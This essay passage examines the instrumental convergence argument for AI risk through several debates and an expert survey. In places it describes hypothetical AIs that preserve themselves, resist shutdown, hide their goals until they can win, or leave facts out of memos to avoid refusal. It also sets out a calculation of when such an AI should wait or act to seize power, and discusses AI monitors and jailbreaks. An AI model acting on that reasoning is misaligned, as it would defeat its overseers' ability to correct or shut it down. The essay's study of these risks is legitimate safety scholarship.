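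He added his own worry that someone foolish or greedy for power might release dangerous AI on purpose. This worry does not depend on superintelligence or on the convergence thesis.

Zador agreed with much of the summary. He accepted that value alignment was important and unsolved, but thought killer robots distracted people from more serious issues. LeCun argued that machines would be much easier to control than people or companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while laws and education influence people and companies only from outside. Bengio conceded that this was an advantage, but could not rule out that a future AI might be clever enough to foil attempts to give it a safe objective.

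LeCun's solution was to have equally powerful AI systems set the objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake data, such as images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who knew the method well, was less reassured because discriminators tend to be biased. He said that if the discriminator stays fixed while the other network trains against it, that network ends up producing the same kind of output repeatedly. An AI that judges another AI's behaviour could similarly have blind spots that the other could exploit. Bengio preferred Russell's proposal that an AI should be uncertain about what people want and avoid actions that might hurt them.

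LeCun then objected that essentially no existing AI was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance, and the systems did their tasks without regard to the objective. Until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Russell replied that we don't need to know how a future system will work to see that pursuing a bad objective more effectively would be a problem. LeCun's description was fair in 2019, apart from games and simulations, which he mentioned himself. It is no longer a reason to postpone the discussion, because companies now sell AI agents that plan long tasks themselves and act on real computer networks.

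Near the end of the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun listed points on which he thought the participants might agree. One was that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. Another was that it should be easy to train a machine in small matters by interacting with it, as parents do with children. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify.

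This was a large concession from someone who had begun by saying that only stupid designers would get the objective wrong. It also shows what the convergence thesis adds: if the thesis applies, an objective that people cannot modify is more than an unlucky engineering failure, because a capable agent has a reason to make its own objective hard to modify. In the last comment in the thread, Bengio wrote that as agents become more powerful, they can exploit flaws in their objectives more easily and each flaw does more harm, so society has less time to react.

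### Turner's review

Alex Turner spent that summer in Berkeley trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, and was frustrated that his theorems were not ready in time for the debate. He later called the debate very confused, although he often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. In his view, the participants should first have specified the task environment, meaning the agent's situation and what it can do there, and said what objectives they thought the agent might have. They could then have discussed how likely it was that seeking power would be the best policy, or that training would produce an agent that sought it.

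The coffee robot attacks the human when it has one errand and faces no penalty, but leaves the human alone when there is a 5 per cent chance of being stopped. With 100 mornings of work, it attacks even if the penalty is worth 30 cups. Russell had described an environment in which disabling the human was optimal, and Zador had described others in which it was not, but neither had shown which was more like the situations that real AI systems would face. Russell's example was enough to refute LeCun's earlier claim, because it proved that power-seeking can happen without a survival instinct, but we can't infer from it how often that will happen.

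Turner was particularly critical of LeCun's argument that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", because otherwise animals that live alone, such as orangutans, would also try to dominate others. Turner answered that orangutans show only that some fairly intelligent creatures do not seek power. Orangutans might behave differently if they were much more capable, he argued, or their kind of mind might be hard to reproduce in a machine. When another reader defended LeCun, Turner granted that a related point was good. Developers will be trying to build AI that does not seek power, so there needs to be a reason to expect it to turn out like humans rather than orangutans.

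LeCun is right that the drive is weak in the single coffee errand, where disabling the human gains the robot only 0.01. The robot still does it because it has no competing goal. An agent that also cared about people would rarely act on a drive that weak.

### The Munk debate

LeCun and Bengio debated again in Toronto on 22 June 2023, this time on opposite sides. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), the motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute.

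Before the debate, the moderator interviewed all four for The Hub. He asked Bengio why an AI would want to harm us, and Bengio gave the convergence argument without naming it. For almost any goal, he said, "a very useful subgoal is self-preservation", and to survive, an AI might need to control its environment, which includes us. But when the moderator asked for the one thing listeners should remember, Bengio said he thought it almost certain that once powerful AI is easy to get, someone malicious or misguided would give it instructions that led to catastrophe.

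Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe us out. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that didn't match ours, much as people have driven species to extinction by destroying rainforests for money. Someone might tell an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible. Or companies, armies and governments that handed decisions to AI might outcompete those that did not, until people were neither needed nor in control. Only the first of these draws on the convergence thesis.

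LeCun again said that orangutans have no desire to dominate anyone, and that "we're going to build machines to be subservient to us". He compared AI safety to making jet engines safe, and said it made no sense to ask for a safe turbojet in 1930. Russell's coffee robot directly answers the orangutan point, because the robot has no desire to dominate either.

Mitchell went further than LeCun and said that current systems "have no desires". She had looked into a report that the language model GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker. She said that a human had suggested using a worker and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 could not access the web. This was a useful correction, because people were citing the story as evidence that an AI had found a deceptive means to an end by itself. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial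 Intelligence*, a machine-made summary, she also argued on stage that a machine smarter than people would have the common sense to understand what we ask of it. Davis had argued much the same. Bensinger replied that understanding what people want is different from wanting it, and his reply applies to Mitchell too.

The summary also records a concern raised on stage about machines with self-preservation goals, and some discussion of deception as a possible sub-goal. The thesis came up, but the case for the motion did not rest on it. Karl von Wendt, who supported the motion, regretted this in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). He thought Bengio or Tegmark should have explained orthogonality and instrumental goals at the start and returned to them whenever their opponents said that an AI would have no reason to do harm.

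That would have been harder for LeCun to answer, but they didn't strictly need it. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a retrospective on the event, quotes Tegmark: "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." Misuse alone could support such a modest claim. The thesis would have mattered more if they had been arguing that catastrophe was likely even when everyone using AI meant well.

Audience support for the motion fell from 67 per cent to 64 per cent. The voting system failed on the night and people voted by email afterwards, so the small change is weak evidence of whose arguments worked.

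### LeCun and Bengio since then

In 2019 LeCun thought simple terms in the objective would easily prevent dangerous behaviour, but by his interview with The Hub he expected making AI safe to be "a difficult, arduous engineering project". He had a design in mind and said he was not worried, but he admitted that nobody had built it and "we don't know if it works". Video Highlight's summary describes the design as objective-driven AI, which would pursue the objectives people gave it within safety constraints and might have emotions such as empathy built in.

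He also said in the interview that large language models were "intrinsically unsafe", and would still be so if they reached human-level intelligence. He did not expect them to get that far, and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years, by 2028. So far, developers have kept building their leading systems on language models, which have become much better at reasoning and planning. His optimism was about the systems he hoped would replace language models, so by his own account it should not extend to the language models that companies are making more powerful.

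LeCun's experience gives him some reason to believe that engineers can solve hard safety problems. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation about his research, he spoke with pride of technology used in car-safety systems that are now mandatory in Europe and have reduced frontal collisions by 40 per cent. But a car's safety system does not make plans that an engineer could upset by changing the system, so this experience does not show whether engineers can solve such problems when a machine has a reason to resist.

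Bengio has changed his view much more. In 2019 he said that superhuman machines were "not for tomorrow" and that the real issues were different from Terminator stories. By the Munk debate he thought such machines might be only a few years away, because more computing power and data alone had improved AI so much. Two days later he published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), where he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

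Self-preservation has since become central to Bengio's warnings. In his April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he discussed self-preservation and deception as dangers of AI agents. That October, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported his concern that companies racing for dominance could bring extinction closer by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own. He no longer relies on theory alone, and said in a panel discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* that current systems were already showing self-preservation behaviour, which researchers have studied in shutdown experiments.

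Bengio's proposed remedy is Scientist AI, a system trained to make honest predictions and not to pursue goals. The convergence thesis applies only to agents with goals, so a system without them would have no reason to seek power. Companies will probably keep building agents, and Bengio suggests using Scientist AI to monitor them and block dangerous actions. LeCun had also proposed using AI to police AI in 2019, and Bengio had worried then about how reliable the policing AI would be. A monitor without goals would have no motive to side with the agent it was watching, but it could still make mistakes that a clever agent might learn to exploit.

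## Marcus, Yudkowsky and Aaronson in 2023

Around the time of the Munk debate, the podcaster Coleman Hughes recorded a conversation between Marcus, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, had worked on AI safety for two decades and wanted a worldwide ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was on leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Nobody uses the term "instrumental convergence" in the transcript, which Aaronson published as *Will AI Destroy Us?* in July 2023. Marcus says "convergence" once, referring to growing support for international governance of AI.

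Yudkowsky made the argument in different terms in his first answer. He said that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, and can't shape what the systems want. An AI much smarter than us that did not care about us either way would get the most of what it wanted in a world without people, who take up space, use resources and might build rival AIs. Or it might wipe us out as a side effect, by building so many power plants that the Earth became too hot for us.

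Marcus agreed that machines would one day be smarter than people, perhaps in ten years or perhaps in a thousand. But he heard "a lot of anthropomorphization" in talk of machines wanting things. He thought it presumptuous to say that machines would by default want something that led to our deaths, and that they would be able to bring it about.

### Malice and indifference

Later Marcus asked Yudkowsky to assume that such machines would exist, as cunning as Yudkowsky had described, and to say what they would do. Marcus said he had never understood why they were certain to try to annihilate us. He added that even one evil super-genius might not achieve much, since most super-geniuses are busy with other things. A few minutes later he complained that Yudkowsky kept assuming the machines would be "malicious and duplicitous", which Marcus did not see as "a logical entailment of being very smart".

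Yudkowsky replied that AIs would not want to destroy humanity as an end in itself, but would do whatever got them the most of what they did want, and that would not include human survival.

This answers the charge of malice. The paperclip machine, which Marcus had been discussing for years, has no malice either. But Yudkowsky does predict duplicity. He had just told Hughes that a smart enough AI would cooperate until it thought it could win, because an AI that wants something people would not let it have can get more by hiding this. An equally clever AI with nothing to gain has no reason to lie. So Marcus was right that deceit does not follow from intelligence alone, and Yudkowsky needed more premises than he stated.

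One of them is about whether the AI's goal has a limit. Yudkowsky spoke of an AI getting "the most" of what it wants, which fits an unlimited goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. An AI whose goal was to answer one question by this evening would have little use for most of the planet's resources.

Another is that the AI gives people no weight, or almost none. Suppose leaving the Earth to us meant giving up a billionth of the resources the AI could ever reach. If resources were all that mattered, an AI that valued our survival at more than a billionth of its total would spare us. Yudkowsky's remark about rival AIs partly answers this, because people who can build a second superintelligence threaten much more than a billionth. But an AI that cared about us slightly could take away our computers and leave us alive, so that we lost control of the future without dying out.

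He also assumed that the AI would do better by removing people than by trading with them. Carlsmith's calculation showed that this is more plausible if the AI is so far ahead of people that it could hardly fail. Yudkowsky had such an AI in mind, while Marcus was often thinking of a much weaker one.

### A rule against killing everyone

Marcus then asked why developers could not simply hard-code a rule against annihilating humanity. "We don't know how," Yudkowsky said. Marcus agreed that nobody could do it yet. He thought everything depended on whether smart machines would arrive before there was progress on hard-coding, so he called the hard-coding of ethical values one of the most important projects anyone could work on.

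Unlike the objection about malice, this one addresses the instrumental argument, because a firm rule against killing people would exclude deadly ways of getting power. In his video from around 2019, Marcus had assumed that machines would have values by the time they were resourceful enough to be dangerous. In 2023 he treated it as an open question which would come first, and Yudkowsky told him that capabilities were "running vastly ahead of alignment".

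The two men also agreed that the field had gone backwards in one respect, because AlphaGo was much easier to control than GPT-4. Marcus had once used Go programs to argue that skill does not make a machine ambitious. Now they were an example of AI that people understood fairly well, but that the industry had moved away from in favor of language models.

Yudkowsky described a small problem that MIRI had tried and failed to solve. The problem is to design an agent with two possible goals and a button that switches it from one to the other. The agent should not try to make people press the button or stop them from pressing it, and if it builds a copy of itself, it should want the copy to have the button too.

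A numerical example shows why this is hard. Suppose the agent expects to score 10 on its present goal if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does. It then has a reason to prevent a press. If its designers add 12 as compensation, a press brings its score to 14, so it has a reason to get the button pressed. If they add exactly 8, it scores 10 either way, but then it has no reason to keep the button working or to use resources to put one in a copy of itself. The difficulty comes from the convergent goal that Omohundro called goal preservation, and it arises even if the agent has no ill will.

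Hughes wondered whether people were already aligning ChatGPT when they told it which answers were helpful. Aaronson explained that OpenAI had also hired hundreds of contractors to rate tens of thousands of outputs, and had used the ratings to train the model. He thought this gave it at least "a semblance of morality". Marcus called it a fig leaf and cited jailbreaks as evidence. He said GPT-4 might refuse to explain how to build a bomb, then help if the user said it was for a play.

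Yudkowsky agreed about the fig leaf but not about the evidence. He thought GPT-4 fell for such tricks because it was stupid, and that a smarter AI would know its operators did not want it to give bomb instructions in a play either. An AI can learn what people approve of, since that is a matter of fact. But he doubted that it would come to care about this, and so do what its operators wanted even when they could not see what it was doing.

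A jailbreak is weak evidence about an AI's own goals, because a model that a user has tricked is doing what the user wants, which is a problem of misuse. Marcus concluded that language models are "a blind alley" for alignment because nobody can put explicit symbolic rules into them. But a symbolic rule against harm would still need a definition of harm, as Bensinger had told Davis in 2015.

### Does wanting come with intelligence?

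Marcus's complaint about anthropomorphism raises a deeper problem, because the convergence thesis applies only to agents with goals. Marcus said that AI systems so far did not really have wants beyond what people programmed into them. A few months earlier, Aaronson made a similar point when Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast on AI safety. He called GPT an improv artist that would play an Australian spy in New Zealand's government but had no actual desire to help Australia.

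At the roundtable, Yudkowsky answered that wanting arises in training even if nobody trains for it, because "wanting things is an effective way of getting things". Natural selection favoured only reproductive success, yet it produced creatures that want many things that once accompanied that success. He saw intelligence as largely the ability to plan a path to a particular outcome, so he did not think anyone could easily separate it from wanting.

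If Yudkowsky is right, developers who aim only for capability will get agents with goals, and the convergence thesis will apply to those agents. Surprisingly, neither Marcus nor Aaronson challenged him on this. A reader of Aaronson's blog who posted as Uspring noticed this, and objected that evolution could have produced both intelligence and wanting without one causing the other. Uspring also thought Yudkowsky's claim conflicted with the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't, because the thesis allows an intelligent agent to have almost any goal, and Yudkowsky claims that it will have some goal.

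Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, made the case at greater length that November in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He defined wanting by behaviour alone, so that an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles. We might say a blender wanted to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. Long projects in the real world are full of surprises, and a system that turned to something new at each one would never finish. Soares concluded that an AI which can do such projects must want things in this sense, and that developers who tried to shut it down would be one more obstacle.

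Soares's conclusion about long projects is convincing, and AI agents now commonly work on long software tasks and find ways around problems, as he described. But a user can change an agent's target from one day to the next, while the standard argument for AI risk depends on AIs having goals that people did not choose and can't easily change. Soares says that an AI's real target may differ from the one it was trained on, just as evolution selected people for reproduction but they want sex and invented contraception. He admits that he gives even less argument for this claim.

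The inference that an AI would resist shutdown is also too quick. A builder renovating a house will find another supplier if the tiles don't arrive, but will stop work if the owner cancels the job. An AI could treat an order to stop as an obstacle or as part of its instructions, depending on what it has learned to aim for. A later review posted under the essay makes the related point that an AI might want both to finish a task and to act with integrity, and that the second desire might outweigh the first.

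Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's who then ran the Alignment Research Center, had already criticised the comparison with evolution in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because developers can shape training deliberately, whereas natural selection had no intentions. He expected humans bred for friendliness to be friendly across the present range of human ability, though this might not hold far beyond it. He called Yudkowsky's reasoning about convergent incentives sloppy and "wildly overconfident". Christiano rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but still thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately disempower humanity.

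Some newer evidence comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), whose researchers asked whether AI models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They split a model's errors into bias, which is the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. In the simplest case

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that answers 3 every time has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half is off by the same amount each time, but its bias is 0 and its incoherence is 1. Across all the tasks and frontier models the researchers measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, but not all. The researchers expect accidents from unpredictable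 behaviour, and think models are less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

This counts against the idea that more thinking turns a model's mistakes into a coherent plan of its own, but not much against Soares, who was writing about how AI systems succeed at long tasks. The measure also describes only how a model fails, so it would not detect a model that did its work well while waiting for a chance to do something else.

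### One try or many

Yudkowsky told the others that he would expect humanity to succeed if it had fifty years and unlimited retries, but he was pessimistic because "your first wrong attempt destroys the human species". In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) he had called this the problem of "the first critical try". Marcus disagreed. He expected more than one chance, and thought researchers could learn from simulations, from deliberately flawed models and perhaps from studying sociopaths, who are often bright and don't share our values.

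Yudkowsky asked how an honest person with an IQ of 70 could outwit a sociopath with an IQ of 130. Marcus replied that many people with IQs of 150 could work on the problem together. He also recalled that biologists in the early 1900s nearly all thought that genes were proteins. After Oswald Avery's experiments showed otherwise, scientists soon worked out how DNA carries its code. But the biologists were able to keep experimenting after their mistake, and Yudkowsky's point is that people might not be able to after a mistake with AI.

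Hughes suggested that small harms would come first. An AI slightly smarter than us might be able to kill five people at most, and people would then step in. Yudkowsky answered that by this logic you could offer someone five dollars, see that they don't steal it and trust them with a billion. Hughes instead compared the process to fraud prevention, where people build defences after a ten-thousand-dollar fraud and keep improving them until they can prevent a billion-dollar one. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that understood its position would behave well until it was strong enough to win.

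So in Yudkowsky's argument, the convergence thesis explains both why an AI would have a motive to take power and why tests beforehand might mislead us, since an AI with almost any unwanted goal would have a reason to pass them. Without this motive to hide, an AI with bad goals would probably show them in small ways first, and Marcus would have much better grounds for optimism about learning from mistakes.

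Waiting is not always the best plan, though. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that developers preserve the AI's goals while they make it more powerful. Let *q* be the chance that they do. If we ignore the costs of failure and the option of never trying, the AI should wait only if

*q* × (chance of winning later) > chance of winning now

Suppose the AI has a 10 per cent chance of success now and would have a 90 per cent chance later. If *q* is one half, waiting gives it a 45 per cent chance, so it should wait. If *q* is one in twenty, waiting gives it a 4.5 per cent chance, so it should act at once, though it will probably fail. Developers replace and retrain their models often, so *q* may well be low. Yudkowsky granted that an AI might make an early, failed attempt because it expected later AIs not to share its goals. In that case, he said, people should shut everything down.

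Christiano's post separates two claims that Yudkowsky tends to treat as one. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. He also doubts that AI systems would lie in wait by hiding their abilities, because training constantly rewards impressive results and so selects against systems that hold back. This is a good reply to the scenario in which an AI pretends to be weak, but it is less useful against one in which an AI does impressive work and hides only its goals.

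Marcus and Aaronson both accepted that if there really is only one try, we are in serious trouble. But Aaronson thought that by the time a dangerous GPT-10 appeared, GPT-9 would be everywhere, and people might be able to use it to defend themselves. Yudkowsky asked why GPT-9 would work with humans instead of with GPT-10. Aaronson didn't know, but he didn't think it was certain that GPT-9 would side with GPT-10, and said he got "off the train" at Yudkowsky's certainty. The instrumental argument gives Aaronson some support. If the two systems have different final goals, GPT-10 would compete with GPT-9 for resources and threaten it as much as it threatens us, so GPT-9 would side with whoever offered it more.

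### Access and the scale of the harm

From the start, Marcus distinguished how smart machines are from how much power people give them. He was already disconcerted by AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 use the internet, open files and write code with little supervision. He worried about "mediocre intelligence that is greatly empowered", and gave the example of accidental nuclear war caused by misinformation and systems people had trusted too much. He called this a catastrophe-level problem, and Yudkowsky shrugged in response.

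None of these dangers requires a machine with its own goals. Access also matters to the instrumental argument because it affects which routes to power an AI can see and how likely they are to work. Power would be just as useful to an AI that had no way to reach the outside world, but the AI would be far less likely to get it. Yudkowsky said little about access because he assumed a superintelligence would find a way to get it.

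Marcus doubted that even a hostile AI would kill everyone. He said that some people live in Antarctica and that people would respond differently to any pathogen. This is a fair objection to the claim that everyone will die, at least if the weapon is a disease. It would not apply if the AI overheated the planet, and it doesn't refute the strong thesis, because a few thousand survivors in Antarctica would not be in control.

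### Aaronson's position

Aaronson said we should worry about a superintelligence's intentions, as chimpanzees should have worried about the first humans. But he was not ready to support a moratorium backed by the threat of air strikes, because he feared that trying to prevent one catastrophe might cause another. He wanted research on systems that already existed, which could at last show safety researchers when they were wrong.

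Aaronson had stronger objections to the standard argument than those he raised at the roundtable. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a March 2023 blog post, he rejected the practical form of the orthogonality thesis and said that at most he believed in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He wrote that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but that somebody would normally have to work to separate its intelligence from better goals. He argued that education has improved people's aims as well as their abilities, and that the more moral side in the Second World War attracted the better scientists. This evidence is suggestive at best, because humans start with a capacity for sympathy that education can widen, and nobody knows whether an AI starts with anything similar.

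Aaronson also doubted that powerful AIs would single-mindedly pursue one goal, since neither people nor ChatGPT do. He thought they might have partial goals, or goals that change. That contradicts Yudkowsky's unstated premise about appetite, and would have been a better question to put to him than the one about malice. Aaronson put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent, and thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

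Aaronson told Filan he agreed with Yudkowsky that a sudden jump from harmless AI systems to ones that plotted in secret would doom us. But he thought it more plausible that AI would learn to deceive gradually, as it learns everything else. As an example, someone had asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, and it wrote a condition called "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson compared this to a preschooler's deceit, and expected AI to deceive at a primary-school level before it did anything worse. He said he would be more scared the first time an AI deceived people for a purpose of its own, copied itself over the internet or covered its tracks.

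### What later events settled

Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if language models had stopped making things up by 2025. Marcus said he would be surprised, and he was right, because they still do it. But Yudkowsky was only saying that such problems might be solvable and that a superintelligence could kill everyone even if they were solved. Progress on made-up facts can't confirm or refute that claim about superintelligence.

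Yudkowsky also guessed that GPT-5 would not end the world, and Marcus thought it would not differ from GPT-4 in the ways that worried Yudkowsky. GPT-5 came out in 2025 and did not end the world. But today's leading models, unlike GPT-4, can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and on Soares's account that difference is relevant. Aaronson came closest to predicting this change. He said that people who told AutoGPT to copy itself and acquire power were getting nowhere, but he expected this kind of system to become more effective.

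## Why sceptics leave the thesis out: a survey of 111 AI experts

Marcus wrote about Omohundro's argument in 2013, so he knew of it when he later left it out. Most AI researchers have left no such record, so those who think the dangers are exaggerated and never mention convergent goals may have rejected the idea or may not know it. Field (2025) tried to find out which in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

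### What the experts had heard of

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest were about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety.

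Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Sixty-three per cent of all respondents, and 70 per cent of the academics among them, said they had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. By comparison, 33 per cent of all respondents said the same of the AI alignment problem.

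Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the results section shows that this was the share who knew the term well or a fair amount. About another 16 per cent knew a little about it, and the remaining 63 per cent had at most heard of it. The abstract therefore makes the idea seem more obscure than it was, though most respondents still knew next to nothing about it under that name.

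Experts who didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" may still have known the idea, by another name or without a name for it. Bengio explained it before the Munk debate without using the term. Similarly, 43 per cent of Field's respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data. Many of them had probably done this without knowing its name.

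### Agreement about drives, disagreement about danger

Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives a shortened version of each statement, the share of all respondents who agreed with it, and the average rating in each group.

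| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
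| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should worry about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Familiarity is therefore associated with about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion (the square of the correlation).

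Academics and safety researchers differed by only 0.36 points on whether self-preservation drives will emerge in AI, but by 1.70 on whether people overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also differed widely on whether we can always turn AIs off (1.64), whether AGI is too distant to worry about (1.32) and whether existing methods can produce it (1.17). This suggests that they disagree mainly about when dangerous AI might arrive and whether people could stop it, and much less about whether it would try to preserve itself.

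The convergence thesis predicts that AIs will resist shutdown, so the answers about turning AIs off may still involve it. Academics leaned slightly towards expecting the drive and were close to neutral about whether AIs could be turned off. Some may think people will keep physical control of the off switch, as Davis did when he proposed putting a grenade inside the robot. Others may not have connected the two ideas.

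The statement was also about self-preservation and control drives that "spontaneously emerge", and someone could accept the weak thesis but doubt that AIs will develop such drives. Someone could also agree with the statement without accepting the strong thesis, since an AI might have such a drive but little success in acting on it.

A much larger survey found more scepticism about power. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and asked roughly 650 of them whether at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not was "take actions to attain power". Yet 82 per cent thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, according to a preprint of the same survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Many researchers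 therefore expected AI to pursue goals in unexpected ways but doubted that it would seek power, which is close to Gallow's view.

### How much the survey can show

Field's comparison depends on very few safety researchers. They made up nine per cent of the answers on occupation, which would be ten people if all 111 respondents had answered. But the published occupation percentages fit a total of 86 answers better, which would mean eight people. Every average in the safety researchers' column is a whole number of sevenths (3.71 is 26/7, for example), so probably only seven of them rated the statements.

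If three of those seven had rated the self-preservation statement one point lower, their average would have been 3.29, just below the academics'. The survey therefore can't show which group expects such drives more. The gap over whether the risks are overstated is much more robust, because closing it would take twelve one-point changes. But a large gap is unsurprising, since people who think the risks are overstated rarely choose to work on AI safety.

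People with strong views about AI risk may also have been more willing to answer, and the 90 per cent who didn't reply may think differently. Self-selection can make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who came to an event at Harvard. Before it began, they put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average. The average among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 16.2 per cent, though the question was slightly different and AI had advanced in between.

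Field's correlation also can't show what causes what. Learning about convergent goals might make people worry, or people who are already worried might read more about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary. The survey did include an experiment, but it tested the effect of reading about AI risk in general. Respondents read one of four passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again afterwards:

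- an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell;
- an excerpt from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy;
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
- a *Wired* article on preventing malicious use of AI, as a baseline that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but opinions moved only slightly towards concern, too little for Field to conclude that any passage had an effect. Field takes this as a sign that people hold stable and coherent worldviews. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

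Conversation may work better than a short passage. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, and Field later drew the nine statements from 42 of these interviews. Gates followed up five to six months later, as described in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022). Of the 86 people contacted, 82 replied, and 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. But there was no comparison group, and a lasting effect was not necessarily an increase in concern.

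Gates explained the convergence argument with the example of an AI that runs a company. The AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it takes steps to avoid being shut down. If people want a one-page memo before they approve a plan, it leaves out whatever might make them refuse. Gates stressed that nobody has given this AI a survival instinct. Of the 91 people who responded to the argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation, and 15 of those also called it invalid. These counts are rough, because one person did most of the classifying and the interviewer didn't ask everyone the same questions. But they suggest that AI researchers who hear the argument often find it reasonable.

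None of the later surveys discussed here asked researchers whether they knew the term "instrumental convergence", so Field's figures remain the most direct evidence on that question.

### Five reasons for leaving it out

It's plausible that many researchers leave the argument out because they don't know it, though they have generally heard of the wider subject. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that only 3 per cent of machine-learning researchers were wholly unfamiliar with AI safety, which the survey defined broadly enough to include making systems robust and trustworthy. Three quarters of the people Gates interviewed had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Gates found that those who knew of either were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments for AI risk. But ignorance can't explain why prominent critics who have encountered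 the argument, such as Marcus and LeCun, leave it out.

A critic may instead reject the premise that AI will have goals. When Field asked about misconceptions, one respondent wrote that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Mitchell said much the same before the Munk debate. If they are right, the thesis does not apply to AI. But this was a minority view in Field's survey, where 37 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals and 51 per cent expected self-preservation drives to emerge. The view is also harder to defend now that companies sell agents that pursue a task for hours, although such a task need not be a lasting goal of the AI's own.

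Gates's interviewees had different objections. Those who called the convergence argument invalid most often said that designers would not give an AI an objective that led to such behaviour, or that people or other AI systems would monitor it. LeCun gave both answers in 2019. These people have considered the thesis and think engineers can deal with it, so they may not bring it up again unless asked.

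Other researchers think the danger is too distant to matter. Gates concluded that expecting AGI at all was roughly a precondition for being concerned about AI risk. Grace and colleagues presented respondents with Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. That is reasonable if dangerous AI is many decades away, but the median forecast for when machines would match people at every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later.

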